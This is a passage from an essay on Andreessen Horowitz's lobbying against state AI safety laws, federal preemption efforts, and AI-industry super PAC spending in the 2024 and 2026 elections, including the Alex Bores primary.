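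The letter also said that "nearly every major developer and investor" had concerns about the bill. That is hard to reconcile with Midha's charge of regulatory capture, because large companies that shape a rule to their advantage normally want it to pass.

In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely says that some of the firm's other claims were false. a16z said developers would need to prove that nobody could possibly use their models for the listed hazards. The bill required "reasonable assurance", which its text distinguished from certainty, and legislators later reduced this to "reasonable care". The firm also said the shutdown duty would kill open-source AI, but that duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control.

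These corrections don't rule out a more careful version of the firm's worry. Many startups build on models that larger companies publish for free. If Meta had stopped publishing its models for fear of lawsuits, those startups would have suffered even though the bill put no duty on them. How likely that was depends on how courts would have read "reasonable care", which no court ever decided.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, described the firm's part as "a winning crusade". Newsom's stated reasons only partly matched a16z's position. He objected to a threshold based on size and cost and wanted more attention to where people deploy AI, but he also warned that smaller models could be just as dangerous, which is an argument for wider rules. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires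 large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-sponsored, was originally stronger than SB 53. The version that passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought it close to California's law. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $3 million for repeat violations, and the law takes effect in January 2027.

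a16z opposes laws of this type. In the 2026 podcast, its chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, argued that safety reports sound harmless but work as a barrier, because "the people with the most lawyers are able to comply". Perault said the firm would "strongly oppose" such a framework at the federal level and predicted that it would leave startups at a significant disadvantage.

Yet the state laws apply almost entirely to the companies with the most lawyers. A startup has no duties under them unless it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and even then it has fewer duties until its revenue passes the limit. Because the laws burden the largest developers and spare almost all of the firm's "Little Tech", they are a good test of whose interests the firm represents, and it opposed them.

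McCune's explanation is that modest bills serve as "beachheads" for harsher ones, and there is some evidence for that. Illinois has since gone further and required annual independent audits. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, reports in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that Hochul wants to build on the RAISE Act. Trahan sees this as progress. But the Illinois audits also apply only to large developers, so the laws have become stricter without yet reaching small companies.

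### The duties a16z has proposed

The firm supports some new rules. Its roadmap would bar children under 13 from AI services without a parent's consent, give parents of teenagers control over settings and hours of use, and require providers to adopt procedures for users who talk about suicide. These rules fit the principle because they concern how people use a product.

The roadmap's proposal for "AI model facts" fits less well with regulating what AI does, because it puts a duty on developers. They would have to disclose who built a model, when they released it, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, its languages and its terms of service. The roadmap exempts "less powerful models", which requires some measure of power. Much of the list also appears in the transparency reports that the state laws require. Those reports also cover risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators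 and the steps taken to reduce risks, which a16z's list omits. The dispute is thus partly about what developers must disclose, and no longer only about whether government may regulate them as developers.

### From use-based rules to one national rulebook

A state can punish AI-assisted fraud against its residents with little effect elsewhere. A state rule on development has wider effects because a company trains one model and sells it everywhere, so one large state can set terms for the whole country. Opponents of such rules must win in every large state or win once in Congress. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* accordingly assigns laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of models to the federal government and leaves the policing of harmful use to the states. By mid-2026 the industry's super PACs shared a demand for a single national framework, Stan (2026) reported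 in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*.

The firm also makes a constitutional argument. Courts may strike down a state law if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Ramaswamy and Perault concede in *The Evidence Gap* (2026) that judges rarely have the data to make this comparison, and propose that legislators publish estimates of costs and benefits with each AI bill. They count more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states by March 2026. That number exaggerates the burden, since Perault estimated that only about 200 of the previous year's 1,000 or more bills became law.

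People who want uniform rules can still disagree about how strict they should be. If Congress overrides state laws without passing its own, there are no rules at all. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium that would have had nearly this effect. It covered state laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but exempted laws that apply to everyone, such as a general fraud statute. a16z supported the moratorium, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

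The moratorium went beyond the firm's principle, because it would have blocked many state laws on the use of AI. Perault later acknowledged a difference and said a16z would let states pass fraud laws specifically about AI. McCune still called the moratorium "the right thing to do", though he accepted that it would have been only a temporary reprieve.

After a second attempt through a defence bill failed, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and creating a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so the White House then proposed a framework for Congress that would override state laws that impose "undue burdens" while preserving the states' ordinary police powers. The firm praised the framework. State politicians of both parties had resisted the earlier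 push, and nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter against curbs on their AI laws, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*.

In June 2026, members of Congress began to combine national rules with duties on developers. The House draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have barred states from regulating model development for three years, a far narrower ban than the moratorium. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day. In July the two were among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes as setting uniform standards with duties that depend on a developer's size. A Senate draft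 in September went further and would override state AI laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

All three would regulate development, and the Senate draft includes the power over releases that a16z calls licensing. To get its national rulebook from any of them, the firm would have to accept the kind of rules Horowitz had called "misguided".

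Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. On 1 December, Trahan announced plans to strengthen the FRONTIER Act so that independent evaluators would work inside the largest laboratories and the government could pause a model whose developer failed to control catastrophic risks. Trump can veto such a bill, and in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes that this threat will produce a lighter law. As of early December 2026, Congress had still not overridden the states' AI laws. California's had been in force for eleven months, and New York's was due to take effect within weeks.

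## Rewarding and punishing candidates, from crypto to AI

A national AI law needs votes in Congress. Most of the money that a16z and its founders have given since 2023 went to two super PAC networks that try to win votes there by rewarding and punishing candidates. Fairshake did this for crypto in 2024, and Leading the Future copied its method for AI.

### How the method works

Industry PACs used to be cautious, according to Astral Codex Ten. They gave modest sums to incumbents who were sure to win and to both sides in close races, hoping that a legislator would take their call first when a relevant bill came up. The pro-Israel group AIPAC was an exception. It would spend millions against a member of Congress who opposed it, and the threat deterred others from opposing it.

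Fairshake combined the two approaches. It began by raising about $260 million for 2024, far more than any one race requires and about three times the $87 million AIPAC raised. It supports friendly candidates in both parties, through one committee for Republicans and another for Democrats. It also picks a few opponents and spends so heavily against them that other politicians notice. Its ads typically don't mention cryptocurrency, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, a guide to these groups. Few voters choose a candidate on that subject, so the ads attack opponents on whatever else might lose them votes. After the election, Fairshake claims credit, and its unspent money serves as a warning to candidates in the next one.

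This money can change who wins and how legislators behave, including legislators who never face an attack ad. Suppose a fund spends $10 million against a senator who would have lost anyway. If thirty other senators believe the money caused the loss and drop a strict bill, the fund still gets what it wanted. A fund therefore has good reason to exaggerate its effect on elections, and election results alone can't show whether the threat is working.

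### Crypto in 2024

Katie Porter, a Democratic member of Congress and a critic of crypto, ran for the Senate in California in 2024. Fairshake spent $10 million on ads against her, which mainly accused her of mistreating her staff, and she came third in the primary. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concedes that nobody can prove the ads caused her defeat.

Fairshake also spent $40 million to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman, a New York Democrat, according to Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*. Both lost, but Donald Trump carried Ohio by eleven points that year, which would have endangered any Democrat there, and AIPAC spent several times as much as Fairshake against Bowman. Fairshake still took credit for Brown's defeat, announcing that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving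 the Senate".

Legislators' later actions are a better argument for the method. In May 2024, two months after Porter's loss, the House passed a bill that the crypto industry wanted, with votes from both parties. Kamala Harris later signalled support for the industry too. Alexander counts both as signs that the strategy was working. Fear of Fairshake can't be the whole explanation, though, because a House committee had approved crypto bills in July 2023, before a16z gave Fairshake anything.

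### Crypto in 2026, and why win rates mislead

After the November 2026 elections, a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, split the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. (White's total differs slightly from the spokesman's.) If it had lost all 18 competitive races, it would still have won 80% overall.

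Supporting candidates who are certain to win rewards loyalty and may make a legislator more willing to listen, but it doesn't show whether the money can decide an election. By White's count, about half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to the losing side.

The crypto industry's biggest loss was in Ohio, where Brown won a special election for the Senate seat that JD Vance had vacated. Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, had said in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career", and the industry spent $64 million against Brown and for the Republican, Jon Husted. That was over a third of its $170 million for the cycle and more than it had ever spent on one race.

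Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general elections. It won only in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent. White (2026) points out in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that Osborn had spoken well of crypto. Fairshake opposed him to protect his opponent, Pete Ricketts, an ally on the Senate Banking Committee, rather than to punish Osborn.

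The crypto industry's super PACs did better in primaries. Of the $48.5 million they spent in competitive ones, $30.8 million supported winners. But they also spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic nomination for the U.S. Senate in Illinois and then the seat.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million promised. It wants light regulation and one federal framework that overrides stricter state laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the group explicitly modelled itself on Fairshake and shares a strategist with it. It also has the same structure, with Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and doesn't have to name its donors.

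Leading the Future said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, Axios reported, but its super PACs have disclosed only $80.8 million. Undisclosed gifts to the nonprofit may explain part of the gap.

The network is connected to Horowitz's 2023 post through its main donors and its rule of supporting candidates who favour the technology and opposing those who don't. This connection doesn't show that the post led to the network's creation. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued that the founders of Leading the Future were responding to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that he doubted "any of this would have happened" without it.

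Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart leads its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. Anthropic has given $20 million to the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to disclose its other donors.

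Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Its staff have given to the super PACs directly, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its own business, a suspicion similar to the one about a16z.

### The race in New York's 12th District

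Jerry Nadler's retirement left an open seat in central Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee was almost certain to win the general election. Alex Bores, co-sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for the seat. Leading the Future pledged in November 2025 to stop him.

By mid-February it had spent $1.1 million on ads and messages attacking Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Public First then spent $450,000 supporting him. One early Leading the Future ad attacked Bores on AI, saying that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", WYSU (2026) reported. This departed from Fairshake's practice, but later ads returned to it by attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was among the network's backers.

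Published totals for the race vary widely because spending rose quickly in the last three weeks and some counts leave out groups that others include. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* gives totals as of early June, and *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a log of filings, gives them as of the day before the vote. The last row of the table uses Citation Needed's final figures for the two networks and the $19.26 million total for all pro-Bores groups from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

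| Date of count | Leading the Future, against Bores | Public First, for Bores | Other AI safety groups, for Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | $4.2 million | $3.0 million | $2.5 million |
| 22 June | $8.1 million | $10.8 million | not counted |
| Final | $8.2 million | $13.2 million | about $6 million |

Sledge's figure of $21.3 million covers only the two networks and matches their final totals. The widely reported $27 million also includes other groups, such as You Can Push Back, which the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds. The $3 million that John O'Farrell objected to was Public First's total in early June, before it had spent most of its money. The often-repeated figure of about $15 million for Public First is higher than its filings support.

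Bores lost on 23 June with 35% of the vote to 39.1% for Micah Lasher, another state legislator. It is unclear how much Leading the Future's campaign against Bores contributed to his defeat. Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, which was more than Leading the Future spent. AI safety groups also spent more than twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him. The networks' own polls don't settle how much effect the ads had. In March each network gave Transformer a poll that it said showed its ads working, but the two polls had very different results, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

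Leading the Future gained nothing on policy, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Public First didn't get what it wanted either. Kovacevich said it had hoped to show that it could elect a prominent supporter of AI regulation.

The other possible gain was deterrence. Newsday (2026) reported that Bores had warned the spending would discourage other lawmakers. Kovacevich thinks both networks were partly sending a signal to politicians, but the signals were opposite. A legislator could conclude from the race that sponsoring an AI law brings either $8 million in attacks or $19 million in support.

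Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it much less imposing. Calvin is a partisan in this dispute, but his claim in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Leading the Future didn't celebrate Bores's defeat is easier to check. He took this to mean that Leading the Future knew it hadn't caused the defeat.

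Bores was also the only candidate Leading the Future spent money to oppose. It spent $37.6 million across 50 races, with $8.2 million going against Bores, $18.8 million to support Republicans and $10.6 million to support Democrats. Fairshake had at least three prominent targets in 2024, so punishing candidates has been tested less over AI than over crypto.

### AI money in November 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future and Public First spent about $61 million of that. In July the two had said they had raised more than $200 million between them (CNBC, 2026), so they spent much less than they had led politicians to expect.

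Most of the money went to primaries, and many of them were easy wins. On 19 May, all five candidates whom either network supported won, including an incumbent who took 78% of the vote. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

Observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. That is plausible, but spending on safe seats was always part of the method, and a group that mainly wants goodwill in Congress doesn't need to pick close races.

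The large exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million, or $5.2 million counting later filings, on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Some of the money came through Building the Future, a committee set up late in the campaign to support candidates who favour data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, whose ads called her "Data Center Darline".

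Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It could point to Colorado, where it had spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman who lost his seat. But it had also spent $960,000 on the Alabama primary of Rhett Marques, a Republican who then lost in November despite running in a district redrawn to favour his party. In the closest races, most Republicans with support from either AI network lost.

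Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left. Even before the vote, some on its side of the industry questioned the spending. OpenAI's president is one of the network's largest donors, but in October the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Whether the method can work for AI

Alexander predicted in autumn 2025, on the day Bores entered the race, that the method would "probably work again". He expected Leading the Future to destroy candidates who supported AI regulation, using attack ads that never mentioned AI. In an article published the day before the primary, Piper argues that the plan had already failed. Piper thinks Fairshake succeeded because most voters paid no attention to crypto, whereas Americans are beginning to care intensely about AI.

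The difference matters because the threat works better when voters don't care about the issue. If they don't care about crypto, a politician loses nothing by giving the industry what it wants, and a candidate under attack gains little by complaining about who paid for the ads. Once voters care, a politician can lose votes by giving way, and candidates can campaign against the industry's money. Andrews did so in South Carolina, as did Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won his race in June.

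Polls support only part of Piper's argument. Although AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue in a survey by Blue Rose Research, it still ranked 29th of 39. By contrast, seven in ten Americans oppose having a data centre built in their area, according to a Gallup survey cited in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), and in November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But someone can vote against a data centre because of electricity bills and have no opinion on whether AI developers should publish safety plans.

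The Democratic wave explains most of the November losses more simply. Other rich donors also did badly that night. Gioino (2026) reported in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. Ramaswamy was running for governor of Ohio, so Brown won in a state where another well-funded Republican lost. Nothing suggests that Ohio's voters had begun to care about crypto since 2024. The change in the national mood explains Brown's return better than Piper's argument does, and weakens Fairshake's claim to have beaten him the first time.

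Newsweek makes a stronger claim for AI, reporting that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favouring the technology. That number needs to be compared with the proportion among Republicans who kept their seats. Congressional Republicans strongly favour data centres on average, so heavy Republican losses would remove many supporters of AI even if no voter had thought about it.

Primaries are a better test of the money's effect, because a wave for one party can't explain who wins that party's primaries. The crypto industry mostly backed winners in primaries, as Piper would expect for an issue that voters ignore. The main evidence on AI is the Bores race, which is ambiguous because Bores, the target, lost to someone with the same AI policy.

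That race also differed from crypto's because Bores had a rich network on his side, whereas Porter had no comparable fund defending her from Fairshake. Alexander had made his forecast conditional, writing that the AI industry would succeed "unless someone stops them", and he had asked readers to donate to Bores to show politicians that the other side could compete. Public First and its allies supplied money that could prevent the industry from succeeding.

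Leading the Future can so far claim little influence on how legislators behave. In May 2026 it spent $260,000 supporting Jay Obernolte. A month later, he and Lori Trahan put forward a House draft that offered the network a temporary ban on state rules, but only in exchange for audits of large developers.
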